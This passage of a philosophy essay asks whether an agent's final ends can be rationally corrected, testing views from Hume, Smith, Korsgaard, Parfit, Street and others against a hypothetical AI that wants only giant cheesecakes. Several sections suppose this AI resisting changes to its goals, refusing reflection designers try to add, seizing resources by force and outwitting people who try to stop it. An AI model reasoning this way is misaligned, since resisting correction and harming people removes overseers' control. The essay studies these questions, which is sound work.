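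A desire can fail Brandt's test and still pass Hume's. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* considers a 20-year-old who wants to smoke. He knows that at 60 he will be terrified of dying of lung cancer, but that is too far off to worry him. He isn't mistaken about anything, so Hume would have no belief to correct. But if dwelling on the facts extinguished his desire to smoke, he would be better placed to satisfy the desires he will have later. Or suppose a woman is afraid of all dogs because one bit her when she was four. She may know that most dogs are harmless and still have to remind herself many times before the fear fades.

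It is less clear that a desire that fades was irrational. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* objects that the test separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, which isn't the same as separating rational ones from irrational ones. A medical student who pictures an amputation in enough detail may lose her wish to become a surgeon, but we wouldn't conclude that she had been wrong to want to be one. Vivid exposure would work like Ana's test of the boxes only if it were more likely to extinguish desires that had something wrong with them, and "wrong" would have to mean more than "likely to be extinguished".

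How the cheesecake AI would react to the therapy depends on its design. If it has a fixed utility function, it can go over the facts about cheesecake a million times and still want cheesecakes just as much. If repetition does weaken what it wants, it might become indifferent to cheesecakes, but it might also lose a concern for human welfare in the same way. If it foresaw either effect, then by the argument for goal preservation it would have a reason to refuse the therapy. The smoker, by contrast, has a reason to go through with it if he also wants to live to an old age.

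Fehige also relies on vivid exposure, but uses it to define desire. On his view, to want something for its own sake is, roughly, to be disposed to feel pleased when you fully picture it. So when you picture something, you learn whether you already want it, but your desires don't change.

Fehige applies this to an example from Henry Richardson. A politician plans to help homeless people in order to impress voters. As he thinks about it, he sees how appalling their lives are, is disgusted by the idea of using them, and comes to want to help them whether or not he wins. Richardson says the politician has adopted a new final end by deliberating, while Fehige says he has discovered what his ends were. They agree about what the politician should do now. But if Fehige is right, even this change of heart corrected only the politician's belief about what he wanted.

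An agent can pass Fehige's test with very strange ends. He accepts that it can be rational to count blades of grass or drink paint, provided that the agent really desires to do so and no other desire is at stake. An AI that felt nothing could still bake cheesecakes, but it would fail the test because, on his definition, it wouldn't desire them. He likewise says that a child who goes to the trouble of getting a bicycle but could take no pleasure in the thought of having one doesn't desire it.

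### A more unified set of desires

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith adds to Bernard Williams's account of deliberation that an agent should try to make its desires more coherent and unified, much as people look for principles that fit their particular moral judgements. Suppose Ana wants to help one friend move house, lend money to another and visit a third in hospital. A general desire to help her friends would make sense of all three. If she acquires it, she may start helping a fourth friend whom she had neglected, and give up a grudge that conflicts with it. For Smith, what she has reason to do is what she would want herself to do if she were fully informed and had completed this process.

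Smith also describes how reasoning could produce a new final end. If Ana believes that a fully rational version of herself would want to give money to people in poor countries, this belief will tend to make her want to give it for its own sake. This is possible, but it's hard to rule out a simpler explanation. Ana may already have wanted to do whatever a fully rational person would do, in which case giving money is just one way of satisfying that desire.

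An AI whose only final desire is for giant cheesecakes already has a fully unified set of desires. It might wonder why it cares about cheesecakes and not other puddings, and acquire a more general love of dairy desserts. But it might just as well acquire a love of tall objects, or keep its one desire unchanged, since a single desire doesn't need others to make sense of it. Hills, in *Why Prefer a System of Desires*, denies that rational deliberation must include making desires systematically justifiable. If that is right, even an agent with unrelated ends need not be irrational.

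Smith goes well beyond Hume in claiming that all fully rational agents would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances, whatever they wanted to begin with. If he is right, and such agents wouldn't want giant cheesecakes, the AI's goal would fail a standard independent of that goal. The AI could also correct the goal, because it would tend to stop wanting cheesecakes once it realized that it wouldn't want them if it were fully rational.

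Smith expects rational agents' desires to converge because people argue about what there is reason to do as if there were one answer for everybody, and because moral argument has sometimes produced wide agreement, for example about slavery. In *Do the Desires of Rational Agents Converge?* (1999), David Sobel argues that these aren't good grounds for expecting convergence. People who agree about slavery had a lot in common before they started arguing. Each agent in Smith's procedure begins with its own desires, and a love of cheesecake can be as coherent as a love of justice. Agents who are each making their own desires coherent have nothing like the shared observations that make forecasts merge in Blackwell and Dubins's theorem.

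Tastes also pose a difficulty for Smith, who doesn't expect fully rational people to like the same drinks. He can treat a person's tastes as part of their circumstances, so that everyone agrees that beer drinkers should go to the pub and wine drinkers to the wine bar. But if the AI's love of cheesecake is also a taste, everyone could agree that an AI with that taste should bake it. Smith needs a way to distinguish the ends that all rational agents would give up from the tastes that they would all make allowances for.

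### A person whose ends conflict

The same procedures can change a human being a great deal. Suppose Frank has inherited his father's restaurant. He wants to keep it going, to be a good father to his young daughter and to have his town's admiration, each for its own sake. He works every evening, misses his daughter's bedtime and feels torn.

Frank could pursue his ends at different times, by hiring a manager until his daughter is older. He could work out what being a good father consists of, and decide that being at home in the evening matters more than paying for a private school. If he pictures someone else running the restaurant, he may find that he minds less than he expected. His wish for admiration might come from a childhood with little praise, and fade when he dwells on how little strangers' opinions do for him. He might also notice that a desire to be someone his family can depend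 on makes sense of most of what he cares about, and start to ring his mother more often.

Frank's ends come much closer than the cheesecake AI's to correcting themselves. Unlike the AI, he has both a signal that something is wrong (he keeps failing at things he wants) and his own reason to sort it out.

Frank has reason to revise his ends because he hasn't settled how to weigh them against each other, not because he is human or because his ends are better. An AI could have several final goals and still have nothing to sort out. If it values a garden at 1 and a cheesecake at 9, the two may compete for the same land, but the AI already knows that it would give up nine gardens for one cheesecake. A utility function settles every such conflict in advance. Frank has no such function, and he doesn't know how many bedtimes the restaurant is worth. The procedures help him decide, but if he ever finished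 deciding, he would be in the same position as the AI, and his ends would give him no reason to revise them.

### Whether coherence can do the work of evidence

Frank could also have resolved the conflict the other way. He might have decided that being a good father means leaving his daughter a famous restaurant. A desire to make the family famous would fit with this and with his wish for admiration. His guilt about bedtime might fade when he thought about how well she sleeps without him. This Frank is no longer torn either. Most of us would prefer the first Frank, but both meet the standard of coherence, and neither could use it to convince the other.

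Inconsistent beliefs raise the same problem. Suppose Frank believes that he turned off his oven, that an oven cools down within an hour of being turned off, and that the oven is still hot two hours later. At least one of these beliefs is false, but the inconsistency doesn't show him which. Raz argues that it doesn't even follow that he ought to make any particular change, since some logical paradoxes show that beliefs can be inconsistent even when there is no one belief that ought to be given up. Usually, though, evidence settles which belief to drop. Frank can look at the switch, but he has nothing comparable to check when he is torn between the restaurant and his daughter.

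A Humean could reply that the weaker desire should give way. People often settle conflicts this way, and Bernard Williams has this in mind when he speaks of weighing one motive against another. But a desire can be strong for bad reasons, as the smoker's is. New evidence can weaken a belief that is too strong, however confident the person was, but nothing comparable weakens an end that is too strong. Suppose an AI that hasn't settled its priorities has a powerful desire for cheesecakes and a faint concern for the people who live where it wants to build them. If it makes itself more coherent by dropping the weaker desire, it will lose its concern for those people.

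Fehige, by contrast, thinks that people have good reason to revise their desires by cultivating ones they can satisfy together. It makes sense to try to get over a craving for cigarettes or an unrequited love. He quotes Epictetus's advice to want things to happen as they do happen. The aim is to satisfy more desires, which resembles the aim of the hedonistic agent that changed its utility function so that everything scored 1. Fehige adds that constantly changing desires would be burdensome, and that nobody has reason to change so much that they would no longer be the same person. Within those limits, the strength of the desires and the number the person can satisfy matter, but what the desires are for does not. Frank would therefore have a reason to stop caring about bedtimes if he would find that easier than finding a manager.

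## The Kantian view that ends must meet the requirements of agency

Frank could meet the standard of coherence by giving up either the restaurant or his daughter's bedtimes. Kantian philosophers look for a further standard in what it takes to act at all. Many of them are constitutivists, who hold that some standards bind every agent because meeting them, or at least trying to, is part of what it is to act.

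Kantians base this view on an analogy with belief. Suppose Ana says she believes it is raining, but the sight of a dry street makes no difference to her, and nothing else she could see or hear would either. She may be joking, or hoping for rain, but she doesn't believe it is raining, because a state of mind that didn't respond to the truth at all wouldn't be a belief. Truth is the standard for Ana's beliefs even if she doesn't have the goal of believing truths. A belief can also fail to meet this standard and still be a belief, as Dana's opinion of her coin does.

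Perhaps, in the same way, a pursuit that ignored certain standards altogether wouldn't be action. The cheesecake AI would then be answerable to standards besides its love of cheesecake, and could escape them only by ceasing to be an agent. Ferrero (2009) says in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* that constitutivists have to show both that the norms of rationality and morality follow from the nature of agency, and that being an agent isn't optional in the way that playing chess is. He defends only the second claim.

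### Kant's test for maxims

Kant's test applies to maxims. A maxim combines a situation, an action and an end: in this situation, I will do this in order to achieve that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* sets out the test in four steps:

1. State the maxim.
2. Imagine it as a law of nature, so that every rational agent in that situation acts on it.
3. Ask whether acting on the maxim is even conceivable in a world with that law.
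4. If it is, ask whether you could rationally will to act on it in such a world.

In his *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a man who needs money and knows that nobody will lend him any unless he promises to repay it, though he can't. The man's maxim is to make a false promise when he is short of money, in order to get a loan. If a law of nature made everyone in need do this, everyone would know it, and nobody would lend money on a promise. The man would have to imagine a world where he gets a loan by promising and where no one can get a loan by promising. That world is contradictory, so he must not act on his maxim.

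Wanting money does not in itself fail the test. Christine Korsgaard, whose lectures *The Sources of Normativity* are an influential modern defence of Kant's approach, makes a similar point with an example from Plato. She compares keeping my own weapon because I want it, keeping yours because I want it, and keeping yours because you have gone mad and may hurt someone. Only the second is wrong, although it has the same purpose as the first and involves the same action as the third. Whether a maxim is acceptable depends on how its action and purpose fit together. So an agent can often correct a maxim by finding another way to achieve the same end.

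The fourth step can also require an end. Kant thinks that nobody could rationally will a world in which people never develop their talents. In the encyclopedia's reconstruction, this is because all human beings necessarily want to be happy, and their happiness depends on their own and other people's talents. For example, someone who wants to spend her life enjoying piano music needs somebody to have learned to build pianos. This argument relies on an end that human beings supposedly can't help having but that a machine might lack.

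Suppose the cheesecake AI's maxim is to use whatever land and cream it can get to make giant cheesecakes. A world in which every rational agent did the same is conceivable, and the AI would probably like it better than any other. A maxim of getting cream by making false promises would fail, but the AI could take the cream by force instead. Force works whether or not people trust each other, so everyone could use it without obvious contradiction. Human beings couldn't easily will such a world, because they would sometimes be robbed, but an AI much stronger than everyone else would have less to fear.

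### Korsgaard's argument from reflection

The cheesecake AI endorses its own goal, and Korsgaard discusses an old puzzle about such endorsements. On her reading of Hume, our faculty for forming beliefs undermines itself on reflection, because we become less sure of our beliefs the more we question whether they are likely to be true. Our moral sense, however, approves of itself on reflection and grows stronger. This reverses the contrast that Yudkowsky and Soares draw between beliefs and goals. But a moral sense that approved of malice would presumably approve of itself, just as one that approves of kindness does.

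Korsgaard thinks that reflection has to go further. She imagines a lawyer who disapproves of destroying a valid will, but decides that she disapproves only because such acts usually do harm. Destroying this will would do no harm and would bring money to medical research, so her disapproval now seems groundless to her. But she can step back from her concern for what is useful in the same way, and ask why it should move her.

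What could bring this questioning to an end? Korsgaard's answer has five steps:

1. A reflective agent can notice a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act, just as it can notice how things look and ask whether that is a reason to believe. While it is asking, the desire alone can't settle what it does, so it needs a reason.
2. Reasons come from principles, so the agent needs a principle that says what counts as a reason.
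3. If something outside the agent imposed the principle, the agent could question that too. It has to make the principle its own, and the principle will express a "practical identity", a description under which the agent values itself, such as friend or psychiatrist.
4. The agent needs some practical identity because it is a reflective being that couldn't otherwise act for reasons. So if it values any of its identities, it has to value itself as a being of this kind. Korsgaard calls this valuing its humanity.
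5. It also has to value the humanity of others.

The first three steps leave an agent free to want almost anything, as Korsgaard points out. An egoist has a principle that covers the interests of her whole life. Even someone who acts on every passing whim has a principle, which is to treat the desire of the moment as a reason. An AI could think of itself as a maker of giant cheesecakes and make every choice accordingly. It might even feel obliged not to abandon a cheesecake it had started, since Korsgaard holds that people's obligations come from what their identities forbid.

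Critics most often contest step 4, where the argument turns to humanity. Korsgaard infers there that if things matter because they matter to us, then we must matter. But the source of something's value needn't be valuable. Aspirin is worth having only because people get headaches, and nobody has to value headaches. Korsgaard could reply that an agent relies on the authority of its own reflection whenever it acts for a reason, and that nobody relies on a headache in this way. That seems right, but an agent can rely on a capacity without wanting to protect it for its own sake.

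Step 5 is harder still. Korsgaard accepts that consistency only requires me to admit that your humanity matters to you as mine does to me, and our reasons might still leave us permanently at odds. She draws on Wittgenstein's argument that a language only one person could understand is impossible, because nothing would count as using its words wrongly, and claims that reasons can't be private either. This may well show that other people must be able to understand my reasons, but understanding a reason doesn't require sharing it. The cheesecake AI could understand exactly why Frank wants to be home by bedtime and still build across the only road to his house.

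If the argument succeeded only as far as step 4, the result would be alarming. The AI would have to value its own capacity to choose, which would give it another reason to protect itself but no reason to spare anyone else. If step 5 succeeded too, the AI couldn't treat people as mere means to making cheesecakes. But it could still want cheesecakes, and bake them whenever doing so wronged no one. Kant thinks of humanity primarily as a limit on how we may pursue our other ends, although he also thinks we must give people some help with theirs.

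It is also unclear how much a single failure would matter. In a later paper, Korsgaard argues that if timidity, idleness or depression always diverts me from my ends, I never really will an end, and so I don't exist as an agent. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on instrumental rationality, critics have replied that this gives me a reason to take the means to my ends only when I have failed often enough to put my agency at risk. The same problem would arise for a requirement to respect other people. An AI that broke this requirement but met all the others might still be an agent, just as Ana would still be a believer if she had one belief that no evidence could change.

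### Acting so as to make sense to oneself

J. David Velleman defends a less demanding version of constitutivism, in which an agent aims to do things that make sense to it. Suppose Ana walks to her garden shed and forgets what she came for. She could still pick up a rake, but she stops because she no longer knows what she is doing. She will probably stand there until she remembers, or go back indoors.

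This aim meets all four conditions for self-correction. Its standard is that an agent's conduct should be intelligible to the agent, and the agent can tell that it has failed when its own behaviour puzzles it. It can then act differently or revise its picture of itself, and it has its own reason to do so because everything it does already has this aim. But the standard doesn't determine whether the conduct or the self-image should change. If Frank sees himself as a gentle father and finds that he keeps shouting at his daughter, he could stop shouting or come to see himself as a strict father.

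*Inescapability and the Analysis of Agency* explains that Velleman wants the demands of practical reason to be objective in the way Kant thought they were, as part of the point of view of anyone deciding what to do rather than as facts about the world outside it. The demand to make sense is the same for everyone, but what satisfies it varies a great deal. As Ferrero explains, Velleman allows some agents to understand their behaviour as part of a story and others through psychological causes, and nothing in the nature of agency settles which they should use.

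An agent whose final goals changed at random every hour would do badly by this standard. The cheesecake AI would do extremely well, since it could explain almost everything it did by its desire for giant cheesecakes. A sudden concern for people nearby would make it harder for the AI to understand itself, at least at first. The requirement might therefore strengthen an agent's tendency to preserve its goals. Velleman hopes it will also encourage something like morality, because people who live together have to make sense to one another. An AI working alone, or one too powerful to need anyone's cooperation, would face little of this pressure.

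### Shmagents

Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, asks why anyone should care if a ban on giant cheesecakes did follow from the nature of agency. The rules of chess determine how you may move a knight if you are playing, but they don't give you a reason to play. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", which is very similar to an agent but lacks whatever aim the constitutivist says all agents have. If Korsgaard tells it that it can't act without trying to constitute itself as an agent, it replies that it is "perfectly happy" performing shmactions. To persuade it, she would need to give it a reason to be an agent that doesn't come from the standards of agency, since it doesn't accept those.

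Ferrero answers that agency differs from chess. People can stop playing chess and ask whether it is worth playing, but in doing so they are still deciding what to do and looking for reasons, which is what agents do. A shmagent that asks why it should be an agent is therefore already acting as one. Ferrero agrees that there could be beings with no interest in reasons, but they couldn't challenge any theory. Even if one of them happened to utter the shmagent's words, it would not be raising an objection to constitutivism.

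Ferrero argues that nobody, including a shmagent, can merely pretend to be an agent by taking part in agency half-heartedly or under protest. Someone who moves chess pieces correctly because there is a gun to her head is only pretending to play chess, but she is really acting, and she has an excellent reason to do so.

In *Shmagency revisited* (2011), Enoch replies that it doesn't matter whether anyone could consistently be a shmagent. Suppose a philosopher publishes a paper arguing that writing papers corrupts the mind and that philosophers should write books. Her position is awkward, but philosophers who write papers still have to answer her argument. Enoch also denies that a motive gains authority by being inescapable. He describes himself as a grudging patriot who can't stop caring about the flag and the national anthem, though he thinks patriotism is unjustified.

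The comparison with patriotism isn't quite fair, because Enoch can judge his patriotism by his other values, whereas someone who asks whether to respond to reasons at all has only reasons to judge by. But Ferrero grants that an agent can ask from the inside whether it has reason to go on being one, and he doesn't claim that the answer must be yes. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that constitutivists don't need the answer to be yes, because the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) also argues that philosophers have overestimated the objection, and that both sides misunderstand where the authority of agency's standards comes from.

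Constitutivists have a fairly good reply to anyone who asks them for a reason, because asking for one requires accepting that reasons matter. But this reply may not protect people from the cheesecake AI, which may never ask for a reason.

### Whether the cheesecake AI is an agent

Ferrero uses "agency" to mean the capacity to guide one's conduct by one's appreciation of reasons, and to ask for reasons and give them. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) describes a different view, common in AI practice, on which being an agent depends mainly on what a system can do in the world. The cheesecake AI is clearly an agent in this practical sense, but it may not be one in Ferrero's.

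When the AI reflects on its goal, it considers only whether having the goal will lead to more cheesecakes, whereas Korsgaard's reflective agent asks whether wanting cheesecakes is a reason to make them. People face this question because they can notice a desire without automatically acting on it. Korsgaard says that a lower animal cannot do this, so "its desires are its will". The same could be true of a very intelligent machine. It might predict its own behaviour perfectly and rewrite its own code, but it would make every decision by calculating how many cheesecakes would result, and would never look for the justification that Totschnig expects a general intelligence to demand.

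Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that today's language models can't be agents either if they are trained on human ratings. In Sarma's account, an agent has boundaries and stops when it is about to cross one, however much it expects to gain by going on. A human pilot whose instruments contradict each other breaks off, while an autopilot goes on optimizing from meaningless readings. Training on ratings reduces all values to a single score, which the system learns to maximize. Adding a huge penalty for crossing a boundary wouldn't make the system an agent, because a large enough expected gain would still outweigh the penalty.

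Sarma confuses how a system was trained with how it works afterwards. The score guides the training, but the finished network doesn't normally use it when answering a question. The network could have learned to stop at certain boundaries because stopping scored well. Similarly, natural selection produced people who would refuse to betray a friend whatever they were offered. Sarma's argument does apply to the cheesecake AI, which compares all its options on one scale.

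Sarma's worry about imitation is more troubling for Ferrero, who sees no reason to expect beings indifferent to reasons to behave much like agents, except by coincidence. Training on human writing provides such a reason. A language model can write both the shmagent's speech and a good reply to it, and we can't tell from either whether reasons guide what the model does.

*Against Coercion* (2026) is more optimistic about AI systems that do become agents. It suggests that they would probably have a lot in common with us simply as agents, whatever they were made of, and that they could freely refuse a digital "Psychopathy Pill". They might well refuse it, but the argument for goal preservation already implies that any AI that cares about people would do so. By the same argument, the cheesecake AI would refuse a pill that made it start caring about people.

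If the cheesecake AI is not an agent in Ferrero's sense, the requirements of agency don't apply to it, just as the rules of chess don't apply to someone who isn't playing. It could still make plans, acquire land and outwit anyone who tried to stop it. A Kantian could call it a dangerous instrument and maintain that no true agent could act as it does. That position would not make the AI any safer, and it would be consistent with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

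Designers might try to turn such a system into an agent by making it able to ask whether its desires are reasons. But if it expected that reflecting would lead it to bake fewer cheesecakes, it would try to prevent the change, without asking for the kind of reason that Ferrero says only an agent can ask for. Designers could avoid this resistance by building in this ability from the start. The AI would then need principles to act on, but unless the last two steps of Korsgaard's argument are sound, those principles needn't protect anyone else.

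## The view that ends answer to reasons

Korsgaard seeks the standards for ends in the nature of agency, so they don't apply to a machine that isn't an agent in her sense. On the reasons-responsive view, the standards come from the things an agent might pursue. If giant cheesecakes aren't worth making, an AI that wants them for their own sake is mistaken, whatever kind of system it is and however well its desires fit together. Reasons would then do for ends what evidence does for beliefs, because they would count for or against an end regardless of what the agent already wants.

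The philosopher Derek Parfit, a leading defender of this view, contrasts two kinds of theory in *Rationality and Reasons* (2001). On a desire-based theory, an agent has a reason to do something only if it might help fulfil one of the agent's desires, or if informed deliberation would motivate the agent to do it. Bernard Williams's account is of this kind. On a value-based theory, the reason comes from whatever makes the thing worth doing. Suppose Ana wants to visit a lonely friend in hospital. A desire-based theory implies that her wish gives her a reason to go. Parfit would say that her friend's loneliness gives her a reason to go and a reason to *want* to go, and that she would have both even if she didn't want to visit.

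Raz (2005) gives a starker example in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*. Annabel has a two-year-old child but cares only about her career and not at all about feeding him. It seems hard to deny that she still has a reason to feed him, and therefore a reason to buy food. Deciding to kill someone, on the other hand, doesn't give a person a reason to buy poison. Bernard Williams could call Annabel cruel, but he would deny that she has a reason to feed the child unless she could arrive at one by reasoning from something she already cares about. The example makes his position harder to accept but doesn't refute it.

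Being wrong about what to want is also different from being irrational. Parfit says that if you falsely believe your hotel is on fire, it may be rational to jump into the canal even though you have no reason to, because rationality depends on what you believe while reasons depend on the facts. So an AI could have every reason to stop making cheesecakes and not be irrational for continuing, if it had no way of finding out about those reasons.

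### Revising an end by judging the reasons for it

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon describes how reasons could change what someone aims at. He calls an attitude "judgment-sensitive" if an ideally rational person would form it on judging that there were sufficient reasons for it, and would lose it on judging that there weren't. Copp and Sobel (2002) quote this definition in *Desires, Motives, and Reasons*. Belief is the obvious example. If Ana realizes that her only evidence of rain was a forecast for another town, she stops expecting rain. Hunger isn't judgment-sensitive, because deciding that you have no reason to be hungry doesn't make you less hungry.

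Scanlon thinks intentions are like beliefs in this respect. He also thinks a desire consists partly in certain considerations seeming to be reasons. Suppose the admiration of Frank's town seems to him a good reason to work every evening. If he came to think strangers' admiration was worth nothing, he would stop aiming at it, insofar as he was rational. Brandt's therapy might have had the same result, but only by wearing the desire down. On Scanlon's account, Frank drops the aim because he judges it was a mistake.

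This gives ends a standard and a process of correction, but something must also drive that process. Scanlon argues that a rational creature, which has the capacity to "recognize, assess, and be moved by reasons", needs no extra desire to act on its judgements. Copp and Sobel find this plausible in most ordinary cases, but they point out that such a judgement moves only someone who already has the dispositions that make up rationality. Most people have these dispositions to some degree, but a machine that could assess reasons correctly might not.

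Raz ties ends to value more closely, holding that having an end involves believing that it is worth having, at least other things being equal. In *On the Guise of the Good* (2008) he argues for a similar claim about intentional action. People who act intentionally know what they are doing, do it because of what they believe about it, and are guided by those beliefs until they finish. So, Raz reasons, they approve of the action in light of those beliefs, and to approve of something is to see some value in it.

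Raz considers a miner who votes against closing his colliery though he has no hope of saving it. The miner might deny that his vote does any good, but he thinks his principles require it, and Raz counts this as seeing value in it. A man who slaps the bathwater because he is pretending to be a fish is a harder case, since he may sincerely say he sees no value in it. Raz replies that the action itself can be our evidence that he believes it has some. Similarly, if we know someone thinks his brother is a bachelor, we need no separate evidence that he thinks his brother is unmarried.

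If Raz is right, an AI that intentionally bakes cheesecakes believes that there is something good about them, and this belief could be false. (He and Scanlon don't claim that the strength of a desire equals a degree of belief, which is the equation Lewis attacked.) But Raz also discusses an alternative, taken from Velleman, in which an agent treats a feature of an action as a reason without believing that it makes the action good. The cheesecake AI might work like this, ranking its plans by the height of the cheesecakes without any opinion about whether height is worth having. Raz says that defenders of his thesis must reject this as an account of intentional action, but a machine that worked this way could still plan and build.

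Raz's thesis also doesn't imply that agents will find out what is good. He allows that people can be grossly mistaken about value, and says the thesis fits Hitler and religious fanatics more straightforwardly than the local grocer.

### Indifference to pain on future Tuesdays

Parfit's best-known argument that a final preference can be irrational comes from his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and he returns to it in Cogito's *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995). He imagines a man who cares about his own future in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain or pleasure he will have on a future Tuesday. If the man has to choose between mild pain on Wednesday and agony on Tuesday, he chooses the agony. He knows how much it will hurt, that he will be the one in pain, and that "Tuesday" is just a label in a conventional calendar.

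The man has no false beliefs and isn't choosing means that won't work, so Hume couldn't fault him. Parfit thinks we plainly can. The agony will be much worse, which is a reason not to prefer it, and its falling on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it. If that's right, at least one preference is contrary to reason in itself. Parfit compares the man to people who put off an ordeal although they know that waiting will make it worse. Their attitude is much more common, but he thinks a pain's being further off is no better a reason to prefer it than its falling on a Tuesday.

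Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) replies that a fully coherent man of this kind would be strange but not irrational. As *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) explains, she considers two versions of him. In the first, he starts to care about his Tuesday pain only when Tuesday begins at midnight. His Monday self books an agonizing operation and his Tuesday self tries to get out of it. A Humean can find fault with this man because he is more like two agents in conflict than one agent with an odd preference.

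In the second version, the man is also indifferent when Tuesday comes. Street calls him Indy and supposes that some quirk of evolution made him this way. On Tuesdays he still feels pain but is detached from it, as a Buddhist monk might be while walking on hot coals. Once we picture this clearly, it seems sensible for him to book the operation for a Tuesday.

*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* objects that Indy isn't the man we normally have in mind. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that he no longer minded pain and work out that it must be Tuesday. His preference seems to depend on what pain is like for him, not on the day of the week. The test is a choice between two sessions in a machine that can produce any experience. On Tuesday, it would make him think it was Wednesday and give him intense suffering. On Wednesday, it would give him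 moderate suffering. If he picks Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays and has just never had any. If he picks Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's man.

This is a good objection to the comparison with the monk. But a Humean can accept it and say that an agent who picked Tuesday would still be coherent, only very unlike us. The essay concludes that real indifference to future Tuesdays still seems intuitively irrational, and a Humean who doesn't trust this intuition has no further argument to answer.

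Like the tulip agent, the man also has no reason of his own to change, unless he responds to reasons in the way Scanlon describes. A comment on the forum post *John Danaher on The Superintelligent Will* points out that on any day but Tuesday he would, by his own calculation, gain nothing from starting to care about Tuesdays, and that on a Tuesday it is generally too late.

### Considered judgements as data

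Ana could check her belief against the clouds, which she didn't control, but it is less clear what could show the man that he was wrong. The agony itself doesn't seem to give him new evidence, because he already knew how it would feel, though some philosophers do treat pleasure and pain as evidence of value. Defenders of independent reasons usually point to our considered judgements, which are those we make about particular cases when we are calm and well informed and have nothing to gain from either answer.

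The usual method is to seek reflective equilibrium. We propose principles that would account for our judgements, see where the two conflict, and revise whichever we are less sure of until they fit. John Rawls gave the method its name in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Nelson Goodman had already described much the same method for justifying rules of inductive reasoning, so beliefs depend on it too.

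In *Rationality and Time*, Parfit (1984) tests the principle that the mere timing of a pain can't make it rational to care about it more or less. This principle would explain what is wrong with indifference to pain on future Tuesdays. In his example, you wake up in hospital with no memory of the day before. A nurse tells you that either you had a very painful ten-hour operation yesterday or you will have a one-hour operation, just as painful, later today. Most people would strongly hope that they had already had the ten-hour operation, because the pain would be over. If this preference isn't irrational, the principle is false.

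Someone might repair the principle by allowing us to ignore past pain because we can't affect it. But prisoners who can't prevent their torture this afternoon would still be greatly relieved once it was over. Someone might instead say that past pain doesn't matter because time moves away from it. But an exile who hears that his dying mother faces months of agony, and then learns that she has already suffered it and died, would hardly be relieved. Each principle implies that we would judge a case a certain way, and each time our actual judgement counts against it, much as an experiment can count against a hypothesis.

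So reflective equilibrium does provide some signal, since we can't decide how the hospital case will strike us, any more than Ana could decide to see a clear sky. But it is less clear what these judgements are evidence of. Parfit notes that for more than two thousand years people have taught the self-interest theory, on which it is irrational to do what you know will be worse for you. He warns that intuitions which this teaching may have produced can't justify the theory. A judgement, like a dark cloud, is evidence for something only if it is more likely when that thing is true than when it is false. If we would be 99% likely to condemn the man's preference whether or not he had a reason to care about Tuesdays, our condemnation is no evidence about his reasons.

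An agent could also start with different judgements. The cheesecake AI might find it obvious in every case that the taller cheesecake is better, and arrive at principles that fit all its judgements. It would then have reached reflective equilibrium. But unless its first judgements had some connection with what is worth doing, reflection would have made them more consistent without correcting them.

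### The Darwinian dilemma

Street argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) that we have no good explanation of how human judgements could have such a connection. Natural selection has greatly influenced what we are inclined to value, such as our own survival, our children and people who return favours. Realists believe that some truths about what we have reason to value don't depend on our attitudes. They have to say either that selection's influence on our values is related to these truths or that it isn't.

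If natural selection shaped our values without regard to whether they were true, it would be astonishing luck if they had ended up anywhere near the truth. Reflection wouldn't help much, because we would be judging some of our values by others that selection had also shaped.

If selection did favour true judgements about value, realists need to explain why. They might say that our ancestors survived more often if they could recognize reasons. Street's simpler explanation is that parents who felt moved to look after their children left more descendants, whether or not there was any independent reason to do so. The truth about reasons adds nothing to this explanation. Beliefs about predators are different. It was useful to believe that there were lions nearby when there *were* lions nearby, so we can't explain why the belief was useful without mentioning that it was true.

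Street thinks that what we have reason to do depends on what we value, not that nothing matters. Her view would explain how we can know what we have reason to do, but it would leave Indy with nothing to correct. Her dilemma leaves open whether independent reasons exist, but it shows that if they did, we would need to explain how we could know what they were. An AI's judgements would raise the same question about its training.

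### The comparison with mathematics

Realists often reply that Street's argument proves too much. Prime numbers don't act on our senses, and being able to prove theorems about them didn't help our ancestors have more children, yet we know a good deal about primes by reasoning. Scanlon compares reasons with set theory in *Being Realistic about Reasons* (2014). Parfit suggests in *On What Matters* (2011) that selection favoured a general ability to respond to reasons, which helped our ancestors form true beliefs, and that we can now use it to think about what to want. He had earlier told *Cogito* that if there can't be reasons for caring, there can't be reasons for believing either, and we might as well give up science.

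The comparison with mathematics also casts doubt on asking what we would judge if there were no reason to avoid agony. Nobody asks mathematicians what they would believe if seven weren't prime, because seven could not have failed to be prime. Likewise, if there is a reason to avoid agony, there could hardly have failed to be one.

But mistakes in arithmetic tend to have consequences. If three lions go into a cave and two come out, someone who thinks the cave is empty may be killed by the third. (Justin Clarke-Doane argues in *Morality and Mathematics* (2012) that we can explain this using only logic and facts about lions, so mathematical truths may be no better off than moral ones.) Mathematicians who disagree about a conjecture also generally agree once they have checked a proof, whereas people with different ends can follow each other's arguments and still disagree. When mathematicians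 start from different axioms, they can treat each set as describing a different structure. The tulip agent and its rose-loving neighbour couldn't resolve their disagreement that way, because they would still have only one sunny bed to share.

Another difference is that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to want true beliefs about mathematics, while true beliefs about what is worth wanting are useful mainly to an agent that already wants to pursue it. The cheesecake AI, for example, must calculate loads correctly or its 300-metre-tall cheesecake will collapse. So the comparison with mathematics may show that we can know about reasons for ends, but it doesn't show that knowing about them would change anyone's ends.

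### Knowing a reason without acting on it

Parfit acknowledged to Cogito that beliefs about reasons do not necessarily motivate, and he borrowed an example from Korsgaard. Someone may be so depressed that she doesn't care about anything, yet still believe she has a reason to do something because she will later regret not doing it. People who hold his kind of view can say that most of us act on such beliefs because we have a standing desire to do what we have reason to do. MIRI's maker of titanium cubes could know every truth about reasons but lack that desire.

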